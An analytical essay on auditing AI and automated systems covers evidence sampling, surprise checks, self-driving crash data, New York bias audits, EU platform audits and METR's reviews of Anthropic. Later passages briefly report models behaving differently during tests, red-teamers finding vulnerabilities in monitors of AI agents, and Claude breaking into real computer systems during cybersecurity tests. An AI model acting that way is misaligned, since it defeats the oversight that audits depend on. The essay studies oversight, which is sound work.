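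A clean sample supports the claim that recruiters reviewed at least 95 per cent of rejections, but the employer's policy requires them to review every one. If the tool rejected 20,000 people in a year, nearly 1,000 of them could have had no review. Materiality fits compliance badly here because, although an investor can ignore a small error in the accounts, an applicant entitled to a review keeps that right however many others received one.

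Sometimes the auditor can avoid sampling. The PCAOB gives automation as one reason to examine every item, and software could easily match 20,000 letters to 20,000 reviews.

The auditor also has to choose the right list to sample from. A sample from the log of reviews will never include a rejection that nobody reviewed, so it is better to start with the mail carrier's list of letters and look for the review behind each one. If the auditor picks letters because they look suspicious, the failure rate among them is not a reliable estimate of the rate among the rest, and the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project such results to the whole population. The PCAOB also says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, just as doubling the size of a leaked test in machine learning does not fix it.

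### Held-out data and surprise inspections

Leakage in machine learning usually means that information about the test reaches the model or its developers. In an audit, information can leak from the auditor to the company. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's public Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' results then looked much better, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

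A company can do something similar when an auditor sends test cases to its AI system. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that manipulation is easier if the company sees all the questions before answering any. The auditor needs to know independently what plausible answers look like in order to catch the manipulation. AI models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

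The closest thing auditing has to held-out data is a check that the company can't predict. The PCAOB tells auditors to include some unpredictability, such as by varying the timing, choosing items they would normally skip or arriving unannounced. Godinot and colleagues would make a company answer many more questions than the auditor will use, without knowing which answers those will be. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that can later show whether a model trained on the test.

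These measures help ensure that the auditor sees the company's ordinary conduct, which partly answers the objection that the company can prepare for the test. They do less to limit the company's control over what goes into the records, so the auditor still needs records written by someone else.

The analogy with held-out data also fails because training on the answers spoils a model's test, whereas companies are supposed to know the rules. An employer that reads the notification policy and then notifies everyone has prepared for the audit by complying. The auditor should therefore publish the criteria but keep the sample secret.

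### Preregistration and the audit plan

An auditor can preregister by writing down the claim, the evidence and the decision rule before looking at any results, as Zhao and colleagues require for claims about AI agents.

*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a study of provincial funding guidelines in which the researchers fixed their main test in advance, then ran it on years of data they had never read. The result met a stopping condition they had set, so they withdrew the claim instead of reinterpreting it. This is a single case reported by the people involved, but preregistration should produce this kind of behaviour.

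Audits need more freedom than most experiments, though. An auditor may discover while checking notices that recruiters share passwords, and should not ignore this just because it was not in the plan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope as they go, because a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form only. To allow for such changes, the audit report can list planned tests separately from later discoveries.

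A published plan would also tell the company what to prepare for, which conflicts with surprise inspections. The auditor could instead give the regulator a hash of the plan before the audit and publish the plan afterwards. Anyone could then check that the auditor had not changed it.

### Versioning

An auditor has to record not only the model, code and data behind a test, but also which versions of the policy and the law applied at the time.

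In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who had found a way to make an AI system fail wanted to repeat the attack after a fix. The paper recommends saving the goal of the attack, the sequence of prompts, the relevant context and the basis for judging the outcome. If an AI agent helped with the audit, the record should also include the versions of the agent and the audited system, and what the human auditor accepted or changed.

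This makes before-and-after comparisons much more reliable. However, once the developer has seen the saved attack, it may repair only that case and leave the underlying weakness, so the auditor should also try new variations. Also, even if the employer restores version 2.3 of the tool, it cannot restore the workload and habits its recruiters had in March.

### Repeated runs and second auditors

An auditor can repeat a test several times, or a second auditor can repeat the audit. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026), which uses AI models to audit websites for redundancy, describes the benefit as "procedural objectivity", meaning that other researchers can inspect what the model saw, which checks failed and why the tool released or withheld a score. According to the paper, this does not make the model unbiased or correct. In the paper's own tests, some outputs were stable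 from run to run but still did not qualify as measurements of website quality.

Repetition also works better for some parts of an audit than for others. An AI agent carried out the studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) under a human author's direction, and a second AI model reviewed every report. The second model was reliable at recomputing figures but unreliable at interpreting them, and the paper warns against presenting both kinds of check as a single assurance. No human rated anything in these studies, so the finding may not apply to human auditors. Still, a similar split seems likely in compliance work, for instance between counting late notices and judging whether their wording was clear.

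If both auditors work from the same incomplete log, they can also agree and both be wrong.

### Baselines

A test score means little without something to compare it with, as the "flag everything" method showed for CatchBench. Financial auditors estimate what a figure should be and investigate large differences, a method the PCAOB calls analytical procedures. If 20,000 people applied for jobs and the employer's email provider billed it for only 14,000 messages, an auditor should question the claim that every applicant got a notice.

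A baseline is useful for finding implausible records but is a poor standard for compliance, because most legal duties do not depend on how others perform. An employer that notifies 70 per cent of applicants has broken a duty to notify everyone, even if its competitors notify only 50 per cent.

### A ratio of 0.84

An example shows how much an auditor can establish with these controls. Suppose an employer's policy requires that its hiring tool pass women at a rate at least 0.80 times the rate for men, and that the employer tell every applicant about the tool before it scores them. The vendor reports a ratio of 0.84.

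| Test | Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 500 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.84 |
| Auditor's rerun on the same data | 500 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.84 |
| Auditor's test on applicants the vendor never saw | 500 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.76 |

The rerun confirms that the vendor reported its test correctly. The new data give the auditor good reason to doubt that the tool meets the policy in actual use. The vendor may have chosen this version because it did well on the old data, or the new applicants may differ from those in the old data.

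Chance could also explain the difference between the two ratios. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.69 to 0.84 for the new ratio and from 0.76 to 0.92 for the old one. Both intervals include 0.80, so the auditor can't tell from either test whether the tool meets the requirement. If the new test had covered 10,000 men and 10,000 women and found the same pass rates, the interval would have been 0.74 to 0.78, and the auditor could have been fairly confident that the tool falls short.

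The answer also depends on whom the auditor counts. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 women in the new data withdrew before the tool scored them, and no men did. Excluding those 50 raises the women's pass rate from 38 to 40 per cent, and the ratio to exactly 0.80. Both ways of counting are defensible, but only one meets the policy. *Position* (Zhan, Yu and Jia, 2026) describes this problem in scientific datasets, where researchers usually document the choices they made but not what other reasonable choices would have produced. The auditor should set the counting rule before seeing the data and also report the result under the alternative.

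None of these figures shows whether the employer notified applicants. The employer could have told nobody even if the ratio were 1.00 on new data. To check that requirement, the auditor needs a complete list of applicants, the notices with their times, and preferably the email provider's own record of what it sent.

### Keeping a record of failures

Companies that log only their successes give a misleading picture, as do scientists who publish only theirs. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) examines this problem in machine-learning experiments run by AI agents. The agent proposed each change, but separate control software decided whether to keep it and wrote one record for every trial, including the failures. The study covered 1,445 trials on six tasks.

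For comparison, Wong ran 50 trials with a version that logged only valid results, so the 43 that failed left no record. On one task all 30 trials failed, and the log was empty, just as if nobody had run them. The full system recorded all 50 of its matching trials. Wong chose the two tasks to cover different failure rates, so 43 out of 50 is not a typical rate of loss. An employer that stores only successfully delivered notices would have the same gap, and an auditor could not tell from its records how many applicants never got one.

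The records also exposed a mistake in the research itself. Each trial had a hash of its starting files, and in one group of 15 experiments the hashes showed that runs meant to start from the same files had not. Wong reran all 15. The scripts for the rerun deleted the faulty experiments' logs, which was possible because they ran outside the control software. The append-only log kept the AI agent from hiding its failures but did not stop the researcher's own scripts from erasing records. Wong disclosed the deletion, but an outsider with only the final logs might never have known about it.

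The study did not test whether better records help human auditors find errors. Wong suggests planting errors and measuring whether reviewers with full logs detect them faster. The benefit may be smaller than it seems, because in the *Hearsay* experiments a second record barely changed how often AI readers identified the fault an agent had been trying to fix.

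## Can incident and compliance records show that a system is safe?

Suppose the employer logs every complaint about its hiring tool and records 12 in a year. To judge the tool from that number, we would also need to know how many people applied, how easy it was to complain, and how many complaints there would have been if recruiters had done the scoring themselves. Self-driving cars are the best place to study this problem because companies have had to report test failures to California since 2014 and crashes to the US government since 2021.

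### What the regulators collect

California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their test miles and "disengagements" each year. A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required it. Companies reported more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. The reports left out simulations, testing on private roads or in other states, and commercial services. The reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", according to the department's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

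New rules adopted on 28 April 2026 ended these reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and that it had included precautionary and routine takeovers. A company that told its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt could therefore look worse than one with careless drivers. Companies must now report:

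- system failures that made a test driver take over
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive it away or retrieve it
- hard braking during tests on faster roads
- crashes, in both testing and commercial service
- miles driven.

Autonomous vehicle immobilisations had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

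The federal rule is a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It requires named companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury or certain property damage. NHTSA wanted prompt notice of possible safety defects so that it could investigate and order repairs. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes several limits of the data. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. They must file a report before verifying it, and several reports may describe one crash. An amendment in June 2025 added a damage threshold for minor crashes, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

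One report can be enough to find a defect, even without knowing how many miles the system has driven. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. California withdrew the company's permit, and NHTSA's investigation found that a diagnostic check could mistake a tiny rounding difference for a location error and shut the driving system down.

### From a list of crashes to a claim about safety

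Problems arise when people use incident and compliance records to rank companies or to argue that a system is safe. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies four mismatches between what the records contain and what people conclude from them.

A recorded event may not represent the quality people care about, a problem Lin and colleagues call construct mismatch. For example, a disengagement shows that a car's autonomous mode ended, but not that the car would otherwise have crashed. Records from actual use can therefore have the same validity problem as test scores.

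Exposure mismatch means that the records lack the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. In this invented example, operator A has four times as many injury crashes as operator B but a much lower rate:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 60 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 3 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The federal data contain only the first row. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the total number of self-driving miles in the United States in 2025 from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had publicised. The estimate of about 187 million miles relied on averaging two figures for Waymo's share of the market, 49 and 68 per cent.

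Even correct rates can mislead if the operators drive in different conditions (domain mismatch). According to figures published by Waymo, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If operator A drives only in Phoenix, it is about as safe as human drivers there. If operator B drives only in San Francisco, its rate is a quarter below the human rate, although with 15 crashes the difference could easily be due to chance. Accounting for miles made A look better than B, but comparing each operator with human drivers in its own city makes B look better again.

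Operators largely decide what gets recorded and how, and they write the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) documents some of the effects in 2,450 federal crash records. Waymo marks a driverless trip by entering "None" for the type of driver, but Cruise never did, so searching the 2021–2024 records for "None" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other operators combined. Tows are also a poor sign of a serious crash. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 cases, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because fleet operators also collect lightly damaged cars that can't resume driving themselves.

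Some omissions may be deliberate. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had paused the crash video before the dragging when it showed the video to officials. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the amended federal reporting order for doing little about underreporting by companies.

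### What a clean record can show

A company may say that its system has never seriously hurt anyone. How strongly this supports a claim of safety depends on how many opportunities the system had to cause serious harm, and a simple rule describes the relationship.

Suppose each trial has the same small chance p of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of no accidents in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So after n trials without an accident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The sample of 59 rejections in the previous section is an example, since 3/59 is about 5 per cent.

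For cars, n can be the number of miles driven. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show no serious-injury crashes in three of the areas where it operates, and its website reports this as a 100 per cent reduction compared with human drivers in each area.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
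| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's rate there is well below the human one. The Austin record is borderline, and a two-sided interval, the kind Waymo uses, replaces 3 with 3.7 and gives an upper bound of 0.18. The Atlanta record is compatible with a Waymo rate above the human one. A fleet with the human rate would have about a 15 per cent chance of driving 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

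The rule also assumes that someone would have recorded any accident. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so a count of zero serious injuries may later rise to one.

Death rates are even harder to compare because deaths are rare. Suppose people in some area have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash before the upper bound on its fatal crash rate fell to the human rate. With one fatal crash, it would need about 474 million miles. Lin and colleagues also put the mileage needed for severe outcomes in the hundreds of millions. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and says it does not yet have enough to compare fatalities.

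Those miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo reasonably combines data from all of them because splitting it would weaken the statistics, but the result describes the fleet over several years better than it describes the version now on the road. Each new version starts with no miles, so Waymo relies on tests and a "safety case", a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether to release it.

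The same arithmetic applies to other AI systems. If a chatbot has had 10 million conversations without a known dangerous answer, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 3 in 10 million, even if the company would have noticed every one. At a billion conversations a year, that allows for up to 300 dangerous answers a year.

### Waymo against human drivers

The newest study by outsiders, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles, and human drivers covered about 222 billion. Waymo's rate of crashes that would normally be reported to the police was 68 per cent lower.

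IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers made the crash rates of driverless Waymos and human drivers comparable. They removed hundreds of redundant federal records, along with incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred when the automation was off. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, from all companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent met that test, and 64 of those crashes involved a driverless Waymo. People fail to report about half of their own crashes, so the human rate is probably too low and Waymo's real advantage may be larger.

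Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4 per cent higher.

Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers all 271.3 million miles. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. For San Francisco it reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, compared with IIHS's figure of 35 per cent. The two figures are compatible because they count different kinds of crash over different periods. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Neither figure means much as a measure of Waymo's safety in San Francisco unless it is quoted with the crash types, period and benchmark used.

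Injury figures for driverless cars are harder to interpret because the cars are often empty. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the self-driving car, and that this accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injuries. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. Having nobody in the car does prevent injuries, but it isn't evidence of better driving, so the figures need adjusting for empty cars only when they are used to support a claim about driving.

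The combined evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average local driver is strong. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The evidence also covers only Waymo, since no other company voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

### Only the operator knows the miles

IIHS chose its own method, but its mileage data came from Waymo and its crash data came from reports that companies wrote. Outsiders cannot easily check either source. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence, because the people with the best data often have the most to gain from the result.

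They don't think operators should be excluded, since nobody else has the mileage data and a comparison without it would be worse. They want operators to be open about definitions, benchmarks and methods, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where they can. Waymo does much of this by publishing its miles by location and listing the federal report number of each crash, so anyone can recompute its results. The IIHS study goes further, because its researchers judged the crashes themselves. It is not wholly independent of Waymo, though, because Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

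Neither exercise verifies the mileage, but an auditor can calculate how large an error would make Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study equal the human rate. Waymo's cars would have to have driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, or about 136 police-reportable crashes would have to be missing from the records, in addition to the 64 recorded. Errors that large seem unlikely. If the reported advantage had been 5 per cent, a small error in the mileage could have erased it, and the auditor would need odometer readings or some other check.

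California's new rules will give the DMV mileage from every company it permits to test or deploy, though the companies will still write those reports. Jang did without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This method can include every operator, but an operator with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

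Crash reports also have to be read and classified. Teoh and colleagues did this by hand and call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model instead, and it identified the correct crash type in 74 per cent of the cases that could be checked against federal data.

### An evaluation contract

To prevent these mismatches, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions that connect the data to a claim. Like the auditable claims of Zhao and colleagues, it starts from the claim rather than from whatever data the company has. It has five parts because it treats capture and governance separately. The table applies these parts to the IIHS study and to the claim that the hiring tool wrongly rejects fewer good applicants than recruiters did.

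| Part of the contract | IIHS study of Waymo | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and outcome | Avoiding crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police | Rejections that recruiters overturn when they review the application without seeing the score |
| Exposure | Driverless miles | All applications scored, including those that led to no complaint |
| Conditions | Four cities, 2021 to 2024 | The jobs, countries and versions of the tool covered |
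| Capture | Companies report crashes; IIHS sorts them | Who can report a mistake, how, and who decides whether it counts |
| Governance | Waymo supplies the miles; IIHS does the analysis | Who holds the data, who chooses the comparison, and who may repeat it |

An ordinary incident report on an AI system would satisfy very little of this. A list of chatbot failures from news stories, for example, shows that certain failures happen, but it doesn't include the total number of conversations and depends on what journalists notice. To support a comparison, the company would also have to report how often people used the system, what they used it for, and which version they used. If the worry is that an AI agent will email the wrong people, the number of emails it sent would probably be a better measure of exposure than the hours it ran.

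Lin and colleagues have not turned the contract into a protocol or tested it, and they say it needs more work before anyone can assume that it transfers to other fields. Cars are also an unusually easy case, because a mile is a fairly natural unit of exposure and the police have recorded human crashes for decades. Few employers have a similar record of their recruiters' mistakes. Lin and colleagues want developers to plan for evaluation before deployment, because information that nobody collected may be impossible to recover later. For the hiring tool, this would mean measuring how often recruiters wrongly reject people while they still do the scoring.

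## What have independent audits found, and how much access did they need?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Academic researchers and state officials have both looked for these audits and found very few.

### New York's missing bias audits

The impact ratio under this law normally compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool gives scores instead, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor reports figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not cover age or disability.

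An impact ratio calculated at the median score can miss a disparity at the employer's cut-off. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above a hiring tool's median of 55, but 10 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women score below the employer's rejection cut-off of 40. The impact ratio for women at the median is 1.00, although the tool marks women for rejection two and a half times as often as men. An auditor who counted scores of 40 or above as selections would get 75/90, or 0.83.

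An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several of the vendor's customers, provided the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This helps small employers, who may have too few applicants to calculate a useful ratio. But the pooled ratio could be 0.90 even if one customer's ratio is 0.60.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for information an ordinary job applicant could find. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about a tool.

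The law may not apply to some of these employers, so the count doesn't show that about 95 per cent of them broke it. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly: the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

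The employer in the running example could argue that the law doesn't cover its tool, because a recruiter reviews every rejection and makes the real decision. But if recruiters click "reviewed" after two seconds, the score determines the outcome and the law probably applies. Establishing how recruiters review rejections, and therefore whether the employer needs an audit, would itself take an audit or something like one.

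Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", since a missing report can mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it uses one it believes the law doesn't cover, or that it is breaking the law. If only the 18 employers with published audits used covered tools, compliance with the audit rule was 100 per cent. If all 391 did, it was under 5 per cent. The employers' websites alone don't provide enough information to narrow that range.

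The 18 reports are also unlikely to be a fair sample of hiring tools. An employer with a poor ratio has a good reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination suit. Fines start at $500, so a lawyer might well advise the employer to risk a fine rather than publish the ratio.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is not very surprising because applicants rarely know that a tool scored them. When the Comptroller's office made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of them did not reach the right department.

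The department had also checked 32 companies and found one breach. When the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential breaches. I expect two competent reviewers to differ a little, but a gap this wide suggests that the department had hardly looked. To confirm the potential breaches, someone would have to make the employers explain how they use their tools.

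### Platform audits in Europe

Audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act mostly avoid the coverage problem. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company can't quietly exempt itself, and anyone can notice a missing report. The first reports came out in late November 2024. Large accountancy firms carried out most of the audits, but X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing AI.

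Under a supplementary EU regulation from 2024, auditors draw a separate conclusion on each duty, with reasonable assurance, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Many companies therefore received a negative overall opinion even though their auditors found them compliant with most duties.

Negative overall opinions are likely to be common, because failing a single duty is enough to produce one. If a company has 50 duties and a 95 per cent chance of satisfying the auditor on each, independently, its chance of avoiding a negative opinion is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms. A company that published one advertising record late can get the same opinion as one that ignored reports of illegal content, and readers can only tell them apart from the individual conclusions.

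In several reports, the auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor has sensible reasons for this, since the Commission may have evidence that the auditor lacks and its decision will prevail anyway. But readers got no opinion on some of the duties where compliance was most in doubt.

The hardest disputes were about the criteria for compliance. Article 16 of the Act requires platforms to handle notices of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but sets no deadline. The company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor may comment on them. One platform might define "timely" as 24 hours and another as seven days, and both could pass. The problem is worse for the duty to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, because there is no agreed measure of how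 much reduction is enough.

A company that gets anything other than a clean opinion has a month to respond. It must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. Some companies used their first responses to dispute the auditor's reading of the law. These exchanges are useful because they make disagreements about the criteria public, whereas employers in New York settle such questions in private.

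The Commission does not have to follow the auditors' conclusions. In December 2025, after its own investigation, it fined X €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks and for failures in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. As such decisions accumulate, researchers could compare them with the earlier audit conclusions on each duty to see how often the auditors were right.

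### Queries, documents, staff and model internals

Bias audits and platform audits mostly check compliance with specific legal duties. Outside reviews of the leading AI companies try to answer broader questions about risk, and the companies have mostly admitted reviewers voluntarily. METR's reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the best documented. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026 with quite different kinds of access, so readers can compare what each kind allowed METR to establish.

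| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model does a given thing when asked | What it could do with better prompting; what the company does with it internally |
| Model internals | Whether further training or a stronger attack brings out hidden abilities; whether two models are identical | Whether staff follow the safety policy |
| Documents and internal data | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | Whether the company has left something out |
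| Staff and working systems | How people actually work; whether a safeguard stops a real attempt to get past it | Anything staff don't know or won't tell |

An auditor can establish that a model has an ability by querying it, but establishing that it lacks one this way is much harder. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, mainly through the same kind of interface that customers use. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, drawing partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

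Queries are also less reliable if a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at an AI lab. An auditor who tests a model from a company account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

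Access to internals means that an auditor can examine the model's parameters and the activity inside it, or train it further. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such access allows much stronger tests. For example, an auditor can use the parameters to calculate which prompts are most likely to break a safeguard, instead of guessing. An auditor with this access to the hiring tool could work out how much a score depends on an applicant's postcode.

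Documents let a reviewer test the company's reasoning. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material behind its judgement, including internal tests of research ability and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. A reader with only the published report could have noticed some of the same gaps, but could not have known whether the missing evidence would have filled them.

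A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used much less access. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers working this way can find a bad argument, but they can find a false premise only if it contradicts something else in the report.

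Outsiders have found the most concrete faults in working systems. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A technical file would have correctly recorded that the monitoring existed without revealing these vulnerabilities.

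Preparing for an audit can also uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR then found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

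### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most ambitious review, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could leave people less time to notice and fix problems.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

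METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is mostly an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The figures below compare the two rates.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
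| The same data with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in computing power as a cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

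Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and its rate otherwise stayed the same. Internal scores from unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, and an auditor with only query access could not have obtained them.

Even this much access left wide uncertainty, which more access would only partly reduce. The benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, and the best models now get most of them right. METR does not know how closely progress on such tasks tracks progress on messier research work. This is a question of validity, which an auditor could not settle even by reading every internal file.

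### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also checked what Anthropic had already told the public. It saw both the public version and a private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the danger from automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, the company stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

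The public statement was literally true, since the central estimate of 1.97 is less than 2 and the company did lean towards the lower side. An auditor who checked only whether the statement matched that estimate would have passed it. But readers would probably have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below 2, which the private report did not support. This seems to me the clearest benefit of letting an outsider read the private report, since nobody else could have compared it with the public statement.

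The number mattered because of Anthropic's own safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, the company meets the threshold when two things hold:

1. It observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI is plausibly the cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

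METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the redacted evidence, read the public findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

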